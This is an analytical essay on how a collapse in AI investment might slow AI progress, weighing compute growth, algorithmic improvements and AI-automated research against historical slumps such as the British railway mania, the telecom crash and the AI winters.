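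Two gigawatts of training compute is slightly more than OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 2 gigawatts of H100s would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

Nesov adds that survivors such as Google could hire failed rivals' researchers and acquire their nearly finished data centers. This makes it unlikely that frontier development would stop everywhere, but some labs might end up with no more compute than before.

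Labs with long contracts would gain the least from falling compute rents. Anthropic, for example, can't cancel most of its commitments, so it would keep paying the old prices. Microsoft, Google and Meta could use cash from their other businesses to buy compute cheaply, and a new lab with no existing contracts could also buy at the lower prices.

The gain would also come only once, and after that the labs would depend on new chips again. Even if the five largest labs took over all the world's running AI compute, they would have at most two and a half times as much as before, which is about eight months of growth at their recent pace of fourfold a year.

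Compute would also become cheap only if some of it sat idle. If lenders stopped lending while customers still wanted every chip, rental prices would stay high, and the labs would lose their funding without getting cheaper compute.

### How much progress comes from better methods?

AI progress comes from better model designs, training methods and data, as well as from more compute. If these algorithmic improvements continued at full speed, a funding collapse would slow AI far less.

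Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

The number k measures how much a model gains from extra compute alone. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Their estimates averaged 0.168. With that value, better methods added about 0.3 units of capability a year, which is equivalent to reaching the same capability with one-sixth of the compute each year.

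So if training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, capability would still rise at a little over half its usual speed. But this estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the yearly saving in compute could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, and progress at fixed compute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds compute savings of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But that figure measures how quickly the most efficient models catch up to a level others have already reached, which is easier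 than going beyond it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence points to savings of several-fold a year, but that changing some statistical assumptions could move the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

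Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so 10^26 is only five times as many. At fourfold growth a year, training runs would have become 64 times as large as GPT-4's by 2026.

The statement covers most Claude models, but not necessarily the best ones. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the limit. Anthropic says, though, that some of the models under the limit advanced the frontier.

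Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), distinguishes pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, from the later stage of reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Judging by Anthropic's figures, reinforcement learning can produce large gains by itself. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A lab that couldn't afford a larger pretraining run could therefore still improve its models, though reinforcement learning takes compute too.

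### Do better methods depend on more compute?

Anthropic's training runs may have stayed small, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending on compute at about 90 times its 2023 rate. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experience suggests that progress doesn't require enormous final runs, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have found the same methods with a tenth of the experiments.

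OpenAI puts more weight on compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of AI development that starts with building a large computer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pretraining results improved unusually fast in 2026, and that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute.

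Some methods also work better at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the two.

| Training compute (operations) | Compute saved by using a Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | About 6-fold |
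| 10^17 | About 28-fold |
| Level at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 | About 91-fold (extrapolated) |

If many methods behave like this, part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from growing compute and would disappear if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues assumed that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it. Their figure of 0.3 units a year at fixed compute may therefore be too high.

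The most pessimistic published model for a lab short of compute comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long a person would need. In their model, the speed at which methods improve is proportional to

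A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of current methods and E is the compute available for experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. To keep A growing at a steady rate, E must keep growing too. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizon eventually halves as well.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model requires. They don't consider this decisive, partly because only two families were available. The test also provides no evidence on whether new ideas need more experiments, the assumption that matters most here.

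Under OpenAI's own compute plans, which slow after about 2028 without any crash, the model projected that AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. These dates are based on the slower trend of 2019 to 2025 and are probably outdated, but they show how much a gradual slowdown can matter if better methods depend on compute.

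Together, the two approaches give a range for how much a funding collapse would slow AI progress. The middle column below uses Ho and colleagues' estimates and assumes that methods keep improving at their usual speed. The last column follows Whitfill and colleagues' model and assumes that all progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth (measured in logarithms).

| Yearly growth in training compute | Speed of progress if methods are unaffected | Speed of progress if methods depend on compute |
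|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (recent trend) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.87-fold (spending stays flat, first year) | 73% | 41% |
| 1.43-fold (spending halves, first year) | 65% | 24% |
| None | 54% | 0% |

The last column shows the pace at which progress would settle if slow growth continued, though it would take a while to slow that much. With fixed compute, researchers would keep finding improvements, but each would take longer than the last. A short pause would therefore slow progress less than the figures in that column suggest.

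Continued hiring could in principle reduce the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, methods keep improving faster if labs continue to hire while compute growth slows. But if hiring slows as much as compute, the model gives the original result again. They consider such a slowdown in hiring plausible, and it seems likely after a funding collapse, since the same investors pay for staff and compute.

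More researchers may not help much without more compute for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily research labor can replace research compute. In its basic model, the two are good substitutes. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labor can hardly replace compute at all, and extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. The data are limited, and which version is better depends on whether results from small experiments hold for large AI models.

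China's labs offer a rough real-world comparison, because they have far less compute than American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US labs have about 16 times as much. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP thinks that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Each halving of compute would then set a lab back by a little over three months.

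By that measure, a collapse looks mild. In year 3 of the compute model, the world has 4.7 times less compute if spending has halved than if it has kept growing, a difference that would be worth only about seven months of progress. But a lab with little compute can copy methods that richer rivals have already discovered. If every lab lost its funding at once, there would be fewer discoveries to copy.

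Methods would probably keep improving after a collapse, but more slowly. Results from 2026 make it hard to believe that progress depends on ever larger final training runs. The case that it depends on growing compute for experiments is stronger, and a lab short of cash would cut experiments first.

### AI that speeds up its own research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. If they could do enough of it, progress might keep accelerating without more money, chips or people, and a funding collapse would slow it much less.

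Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to that point. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index and asked how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point. If productivity rises by at least 15% per point, progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents launched. They think this figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

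The threshold is much less certain than the two numbers make it look. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, but writing code faster doesn't speed up an experiment that needs a month on thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, which a shortage of capital could limit.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that if the most important new methods show their benefits only at large scale, a rapid takeoff driven by software alone is less likely. Even AIs that could do research as well as humans would still have to wait for chips.

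AI systems that do research also need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways that better technology helps research: each chip supports more AI research, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. The first would be especially useful after a crash, because labs could do more research with a fixed stock of compute. But customers would be bidding for the same chips, so a lab that needed cash would have to choose between using them to serve customers and using them to improve its next model.

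OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AI to contribute more to AI research. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could produce a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says progress may speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). McCandlish also calls compute an important foundation for AI research. OpenAI says automation explains only part of its recent gains.

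So the effect of a collapse depends a good deal on when it happens. If investors withdrew in 2027, while AI research still relied on growing budgets, labs would lose much of what drives their progress. If they withdrew after AI had passed the threshold, the compute already installed might keep progress accelerating, if labs could still afford to run it.

### How long would AI be delayed?

Most published opinions on how much a funding collapse would delay AI come from essays and the comments under them. Benjamin Todd, who has written about what an AI crash would mean for AI safety, expects a modest delay. He suggested that a 50% fall in AI share prices might push back his estimate of when transformative AI arrives by a couple of years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects a financial crisis to have at most a modest effect on when dangerous superintelligence arrives.

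A reader of Todd's essay replied that a burst AI bubble could slow AI progress far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI progress depends on exponential improvements in compute and methods, which depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would break both trends. Many other products don't need that kind of growth. Apple, for example, held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so losing outside money would hardly have hurt the iPhone.

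Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot for as long as investment in compute stayed well below its old level. But he thought share prices could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers earn steady revenue from other businesses. He also pointed out that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. A cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances could have brought investors back. The reader was partly persuaded and came to think it less likely that lower investment would lead to weaker models, which would in turn reduce investment further.

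Todd and his critic therefore disagree mainly about how long spending would stay down. Those who expect a modest slowdown assume that money would return before the compute already on order ran out, while pessimists assume that growth would not resume once interrupted. Todd's first argument has weakened since he wrote the essay, as he acknowledges, because much more of the spending now relies on debt. His second still holds, since labs order compute well in advance.

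Nesov's view is closer to Todd's. He thinks a burst bubble might leave the largest models of 2031 with as little as a third of the compute he would otherwise expect. His optimistic projection was 200 to 400 times the compute of the models in use when he wrote, so a threefold cut would still leave roughly 70 to 130 times as much.

The earlier estimates can roughly quantify this disagreement. They give the progress lost while spending is halved, relative to a world where training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

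| How long spending stays halved | Delay if methods are unaffected | Delay if methods depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | About 8 months | About 18 months |
| Five years | About 2 years | About 4 years |

The length of the pause matters at least as much as the dispute about methods. If growth in training compute was going to slow to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a two-year halving would delay progress by only about 5 to 15 months. The delay could be longer than the table shows if labs moved most of their research chips to serving customers, and shorter if AI took over much of the research.

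Forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive later after a crash partly because the crash might be a sign that AI was already improving more slowly, or proving less useful, than investors had hoped. If so, they would be right to expect a delay even if every lab kept its funding. If shares fell because of a war or a rise in interest rates, forecasters would have much less reason to change their forecasts, unless spending on compute fell too.

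## How long did investment take to recover after earlier technology bubbles?

World chip sales took four years to regain their peak after the internet bubble burst in 2000. US businesses took 15 years to spend as much on communications equipment as they had in 2000. British railway companies invested a record sum in 1847 and still hadn't matched it by 1870. Use of the technology kept growing during all three slumps.

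The table shows how long each funding pause lasted, from the peak year to the first year when spending matched that peak, without adjusting for inflation. For US railroads, it uses miles of new line as a rough proxy for spending.

| Case | Peak | Low point | Fall | Peak regained | Use of the technology meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s boom | £11.0 million (1839) | £4.8 million (1843) | 56% | 1845, after 6 years | Miles in service rose 2.5-fold |
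| British railways, 1840s boom | £43.9 million (1847) | £9.0 million (1856) | 79% | Not by 1870 | Revenue tripled by 1860 |
| US railroads | 7,379 miles (1871) | 1,711 miles (1875) | 77% | 1881, after 10 years | Freight on 13 railroads nearly tripled |
| US communications equipment | $123.3 billion (2000) | $82.2 billion (2003) | 33% | 2015, after 15 years | Internet traffic roughly doubled each year at first |
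| US computers, software and other information equipment | $327.3 billion (2000) | $305.5 billion (2002) | 7% | 2004, after 4 years | Businesses got more computing for less money |
| World chip sales | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 32% | 2004, after 4 years | Internet and mobile phone use kept growing |

### The British railway mania of the 1840s

British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen 64% by the end of 1849, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Railway spending peaked two years after the shares, rising from £13.1 million in 1845 to £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of the country's output, according to his *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

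Spending lagged because a railway took years to build. Parliament had to authorize each line, work usually started about a year later, and construction took several more years. Parliament authorized 4,538 miles in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. Investors could also pay for their shares in instalments, as the research website *Railway Mania* explains, so companies were still collecting money for shares that had already lost much of their value. By 1850 few shareholders wanted to keep building, but a half-built line earned nothing, so they finished the lines to earn a small return, spending as much that year as in 1845.

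After that, spending stayed at around £10 million a year for a decade. Construction fell too. *Increases in Length of Railway Line Opened for Traffic for Great Britain*, a series from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows 1,182 miles opened in 1848 and 269 in 1851. No later year on record matched 1848.

Meanwhile, rail traffic more than doubled. *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (Ville, 2004) reports that passenger numbers rose from 72.9 million in 1850 to 153.5 million in 1860, and freight rose from 38 million tons to 88 million.

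Investors stayed away because the new lines had cost too much and earned too little. The East Anglian Railway's promoters, for example, expected to spend £764,400 and make a yearly profit of £58,506, or 7.7%. They spent £1.25 million on a shorter network than planned, and its revenue in 1855 was £46,694, or 3.7% of the cost, before expenses such as staff and coal.

Across the industry, revenue per mile fell 27% from 1845 to 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. The 2012 paper gives higher figures and a steeper fall: 40% by 1850. Traffic grew quickly, but companies were still adding lines, so revenue per mile recovered slowly.

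Ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858, when risk-free British government bonds paid 3% to 3.5%. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) sums up the mood around 1860: "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways."

Promoters got around this reluctance in the 1860s, when building contractors and new finance companies raised money through opaque securities. Investment reached about £30 million in 1865, though the official figures leave out some of the borrowing. Two estimates from 1866 put such securities at between £5 million and £10 million in total, so even if companies had issued all of them in 1865, spending would have been below the 1847 peak. The boom ended in financial crises in 1866 and 1867. Railway capital grew by about £22 million a year from 1870 to 1875, half the 1847 rate, so the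 pause probably lasted beyond 1875.

British railway investors as a group never regained their 1845 returns. Companies earned 5.48% on their total capital that year, 3.31% in 1850 and 4.83% in 1872. Returns were generally below the cost of capital after the mid-1870s and kept falling until about 1900, according to *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009).

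The smaller boom of the 1830s ended much better. Spending fell by more than half between 1839 and 1843 but passed its old peak in 1845, and investors who had held on earned above-market returns. Odlyzko argues that this success helped cause the later disaster, because people who remembered it dismissed warnings about the 1840s boom. An investor in 1849 judging by the previous slump would have expected spending to recover in about six years.

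Historians disagree about why investors misjudged the railways so badly. Odlyzko thinks they ignored public evidence that there would not be enough traffic. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), the economists Gareth Campbell and John Turner examined investor records and concluded that very few investors were naive, and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

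In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (2010), Campbell and Turner also tested Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, in which share prices fall because investors demand a higher return as a technology spreads. The model's original examples were early American railroads and the internet. Campbell and Turner found little evidence for it in a daily index of British railway shares from 1843 to 1850.

### American railroads after 1873

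In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after financing a railroad to the Pacific Northwest. The financial panic that followed deepened a slump in railroad construction that had already begun. NBER's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States* shows that new mileage peaked at 7,379 miles in 1871 and had fallen 44% by 1873. NBER's quarterly series *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States* shows that builders laid 46% less track in the first half of 1873 than a year earlier.

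Building reached its low in 1875, with 1,711 new miles, and passed its old peak in 1881. The quarterly series starts only in 1872, but it has the same low and recovery years.

Freight kept growing after 1873, though much more slowly at first. NBER's *Freight Ton-Miles, Thirteen Railroads for United States* measures traffic in ton-miles (one ton of goods carried one mile). Traffic on those railroads grew about 17% a year from 1865 to 1873, only 2.4% a year from 1873 to 1875, and about 18% a year from 1877 to 1880. These 13 railroads may have done better than the rest of the industry.

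The rail network grew less than its traffic. Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* gives 66,237 miles in 1873 and 82,146 in 1880 for the railroads that reported their earnings, a rise of 24%. Freight on the 13 railroads rose 94%, so by 1880 railroads had good reason to build again.

American railway building recovered much sooner than British building had, perhaps because the American boom was smaller relative to its industry, which made its peak easier to match later. Britain's network grew by about 35% in 1848 alone, while the American network grew by 14% in 1871.

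The 1881 recovery also did not last. Building peaked again in 1882, fell 74% by 1885 and set a record of 12,876 miles in 1887. It then stayed below 7,000 miles a year for the next 24 years. The same industry in the same country had a ten-year pause, a five-year pause and a decline that looks permanent, so any single case is a weak guide to the next.

### The internet and telecom crash

Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable across the US. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at about $100 billion. In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, McCarthy attributes an unsustainable surge in communications investment in 2000 to overly optimistic profit expectations.

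US business spending on communications equipment fell from $123.3 billion in 2000 to $82.2 billion in 2003, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. It did not pass the 2000 figure until 2015. These figures cover equipment bought by all kinds of businesses, so spending by telecom companies probably fell more steeply.

The 2008 financial crisis accounts for part of that delay. Spending grew 6.6% a year from 2003 to 2007. If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have regained its peak in 2010, and the pause would still have lasted ten years.

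Other kinds of technology spending recovered faster. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* gives a total of $450.6 billion for 2000. Excluding communications equipment leaves $327.3 billion, mostly for computers and software but also for items such as instruments and copiers. This spending fell only 7% and passed its old peak in 2004.

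Computers alone did worse. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* shows spending on them falling 23%, from $103.2 billion in 2000 to $79.7 billion in 2002, and regaining its peak only in 2012. But computers were getting cheaper fast. Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explains how spending can fall while purchases rise:

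growth in purchases = (1 + change in spending) ÷ (1 + change in price) − 1

Businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2002 than in 2000, but by Doms's figures, computer prices fell about 30% over 2001 and 2002. Businesses therefore got roughly 10% more computing in 2002 than in 2000 (0.77 ÷ 0.7 = 1.1).

A discontinued Bureau of Economic Analysis series tracks investment in computers, software and communications equipment, adjusted for price changes. On that measure, investment fell about 5% and passed its 2000 level in 2003. The crash therefore caused a pause of either three or 15 years, depending on whether one adjusts for prices and which equipment one includes.

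Chipmakers suffered a short, deep slump. Worldwide chip sales fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, barely changed in 2002, and reached $213 billion in 2004, according to industry figures. Chipmakers could replace some of the lost demand from telecom companies by selling to makers of phones and consumer electronics, while makers of fiber-optic equipment had few other customers.

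To work out how much of the boom had been a mistake, Doms used a Federal Reserve model that estimates how much businesses should invest in technology, given its cost. Falling prices explained most of the growth in investment up to 1998. For 1999 the model predicted growth of 14.7%, but investment grew 20.5%. For 2001 it predicted growth of 7.9%, but investment fell 7.8%. Doms found clear overinvestment in telecom and internet companies, but strong productivity growth made him doubt that businesses in general had bought too much technology.

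The two Federal Reserve studies differ on the effect of the Y2K bug, a fault that many companies feared would crash their computers on January 1, 2000. McCarthy thinks preparations for it boosted spending on computers and software, but Doms found that Y2K played a minor role at best.

The growth rate of investment recovered more slowly than its level. Spending on information equipment and software grew 12% a year from 1995 to 2000, and it didn't pass its 2000 peak until 2006, when it reached $478 billion. If it had kept growing at 12%, it would have reached about $900 billion that year. Doms (2005), in *IT Investment*, asked whether the "glory days" would ever return. Growth didn't reach 10% again until 2021.

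### What brought spending back

Bankruptcy can make a failed network useful again. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a fiber network, borrows $800 million of that at 10%, and earns $30 million a year after running costs. It owes $80 million a year in interest, so it goes bankrupt. If a buyer then pays $150 million for the network, the same $30 million is a 20% return. The buyer could cut prices until the network earned only $20 million and still make 13%.

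But the cheap sale discourages anyone from building another network. A new one would still cost $1 billion, and at the prices the buyer charges, it would return 2% or 3%. Bankruptcies therefore help customers quickly but may delay new investment for years, which fits the pattern in telecom.

FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* lists Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks among the telecom companies that went bankrupt. Global Crossing reported about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million the following year.

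British railways had no such reset in the 1850s. Parliament had limited their borrowing, so ordinary shareholders took most of the losses, and bankruptcy was almost unknown before 1866. American railroads relied much more on debt, and large parts of the industry went bankrupt several times during the nineteenth century. This difference may be another reason American building recovered faster, but two countries are too few to tell.

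New building makes sense again once demand has filled the spare capacity. The wait depends on how fast demand grows:

years to fill = ln(capacity ÷ current use) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth in use)

A network with twice the capacity it needs fills up in about seven years if use grows 10% a year, and in one year if use doubles. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year around 2000, but some companies had planned for far more. WorldCom claimed its traffic was growing tenfold a year, while Global Crossing was reporting a doubling. A network built for three years of tenfold annual growth would have had 125 times the capacity it needed if traffic had only doubled each year, and filling it would have taken another seven years. Better optical equipment made the glut worse by letting each existing fiber carry more.

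Cheaper credit helps some investments much more than others. Doms gives a formula for what it costs a business to use a piece of equipment for a year:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − change in price)

Suppose a $1,000 computer loses 10% of its value a year from age and another 20% because new computers get cheaper. Counting interest and lost value, it costs $360 a year to own at 6% interest and $320 at 2%, only 11% less. The same cut in interest halves the yearly cost of $1,000 worth of railway, from $80 to $40, if the railway wears out at 2% a year and otherwise keeps its price.

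Low interest rates therefore helped railways more than they could help computers. Savers in the 1860s also disliked earning so little on safe bonds. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, often repeated a saying that "John Bull can stand a good deal, but he cannot stand two per cent," meaning that the typical Englishman would put money into foolish projects if safe ones paid too little. In the US, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% at the end of 2000 to 1% in 2003, but telecom spending did not recover until 2015 because companies had more capacity than they could sell, which cheaper loans could not change.

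### Why the Nasdaq took 15 years

The Nasdaq closed at a record 5,049 in March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002, and did not pass its record until April 2015. To recover from that fall, the index had to rise about 350%. This took twelve and a half years, even though the index grew quickly from its very low base, at nearly 13% a year.

The old record had depended on how much investors would pay for each dollar of profit. Suppose they paid 100 times yearly profits at the peak and later settled at 25 times. Profits would then have to quadruple before the price returned to its old level. At 10% growth a year, that takes about 15 years. (The two multiples are made up, but they give an idea of the problem.)

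That calculation doesn't include traffic. If internet traffic doubles while the price of carrying it halves, telecom companies earn nothing extra, so an investor who correctly predicted the internet's growth could still have lost money by investing in the companies that owned the cables. Many of the profits went to companies that used the cheap networks, including some, such as Google, that had not yet gone public in 2000.

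The Nasdaq is therefore a poor measure of how long investment paused. By the time the index recovered, chip sales had been above their 2000 level for more than a decade.

### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez proposes that these episodes follow a pattern. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including steam and railways, cars and mass production, and information technology. In her account, each begins with an installation phase, in which investors chase high returns and build far more infrastructure than customers can yet use. A crash follows, then a readjustment that may last a few years or more than a decade. In the deployment phase that comes next, companies across the economy use the infrastructure and profit from the technology itself rather than from speculating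 on it.

British railways fit this pattern fairly well. The mania tripled the network, share prices crashed, and from about 1850 Britain had a quarter century of unusually strong growth. Internet users also benefited from networks whose builders had gone bankrupt.

Critics object that Perez chose technologies already known to have succeeded. If 20 technologies attract a bubble and five of them go on to change the economy, a study of only those five will show wide deployment after every crash, so investors can't use it to estimate the odds for the next one. The satellite phone company Iridium, for example, spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999. Satellite phones remained a niche product even though new owners bought the company for about $25 million.

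The timing of crashes is also a problem for Perez's theory. In a 2024 paper, Odlyzko argues that the 1860s boom raises doubts about standard long-cycle models, because Britain had three huge bursts of railway building in three decades. An observer in 1843 or 1850 could not have known whether the latest crash was the one that separated the two phases. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point. That may be right, but a theory that can fit either one crash or two is hard to test.

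The theory also gives little basis for predicting how long spending will stay down. Railway deployment in Britain went ahead with yearly investment at about a quarter of its peak. Perez's account gives better grounds for expecting people to keep using a technology after a crash than for forecasting when investment will recover.

### Why some crashes do more damage

William Quinn and John Turner compare bubbles over three centuries in *Boom and Bust* (2020). They think a bubble needs easily traded assets, plenty of money and credit, speculators, and a trigger, usually a new technology or a government policy. How much it harms the wider economy depends largely on whether banks hold the assets or have lent against them. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but if banks also lose money on loans, they may stop lending even to businesses that had nothing to do with the bubble.

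The British crises of 1866 and 1867 illustrate the difference. In May 1866 Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house with links to railway contractors, collapsed. Depositors and lenders panicked, and the government had to relax the limits on issuing banknotes. A year later several of the largest railways nearly went bankrupt. Railways were a far bigger industry, but the losses were spread among many investors who could not all demand their money at once. The financial system survived even though the government refused to help.

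The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders and bondholders, and the US recession of 2001 was short and mild. The housing crash of 2008 did much more harm because banks had lent heavily against houses.

The 2008 crash did more harm to the economy than the dot-com crash, but less to technology spending. US investment in information equipment and software fell 14% after 2000 and took six years to recover. After 2008 it fell only 5% and set a new record in 2010. Businesses had not overspent on technology before 2008, so they had no glut to work through once credit returned. Bank debt seems to determine how far the losses spread, while how long investors stay away from the technology seems to depend more on the amount of unused capacity.

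## Would a pause in AI be shorter or longer than those?

A pause in AI spending would probably end sooner than the long railway and telecom pauses, as long as customers still found AI worth paying for. AI chips age quickly, so a chip glut couldn't last for decades. But AI research has already had two funding slumps, known as AI winters. Most accounts date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though the second may have lasted 20 years.

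### The first AI winter

In the 1960s, the US military agency now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI research than the rest of the world combined, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

In 1966 a panel of scientists sponsored by the US government published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and dismissed much of it. According to Haigh, the council had commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. The review also worried American officials. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how DARPA then moved money out of robotics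 and into research with a direct military use.

Politics mattered too. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted military funding of basic research, and George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical uses from AI researchers. Basic research fell from about 60% of the agency's computing budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002). DARPA also declined to renew a speech recognition program that had cost $3 million a year.

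Few funding figures cover AI alone. DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979. Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter, because membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But membership reflects interest in a field, which can grow while its largest laboratories lose grants.

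The drought ended when DARPA's leaders changed and researchers had something new to offer. The agency's computing budget had recovered to $82 million by 1982. American officials also feared falling behind Japan, whose government was funding an ambitious computing project. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a program that was to spend $1 billion over ten years.

### The second AI winter

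The next promising technology was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, worked out how to assemble customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. Companies also bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

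Expert systems turned out to be unreliable outside their narrow subjects and expensive to keep up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, as Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), and few companies could afford that. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun soon did the same work as Lisp machines for less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its attempt to build a self-driving military vehicle.

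US government funding didn't fall right away. The National Research Council gives these figures for all federal AI research, including Strategic Computing:

| Year | Federal AI funding |
|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million |
| 1985 | $157 million |
| 1986 | $252 million |
| 1987 | $257 million |
| 1988 | $274 million |

The cuts came later and in stages. DARPA's basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Strategic Computing disappeared from the agency's budget in 1993, but Roland shows that much of its work continued under a new program for high-performance computing, without the goal of machine intelligence.

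Haigh says this drought lasted about two decades, until a different method, deep learning, revived the field in the 2010s. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data. Some researchers had worked on neural networks throughout, under names such as machine learning. The usual end date of 1993 therefore seems too early, at least for anyone hoping to raise money for "AI".

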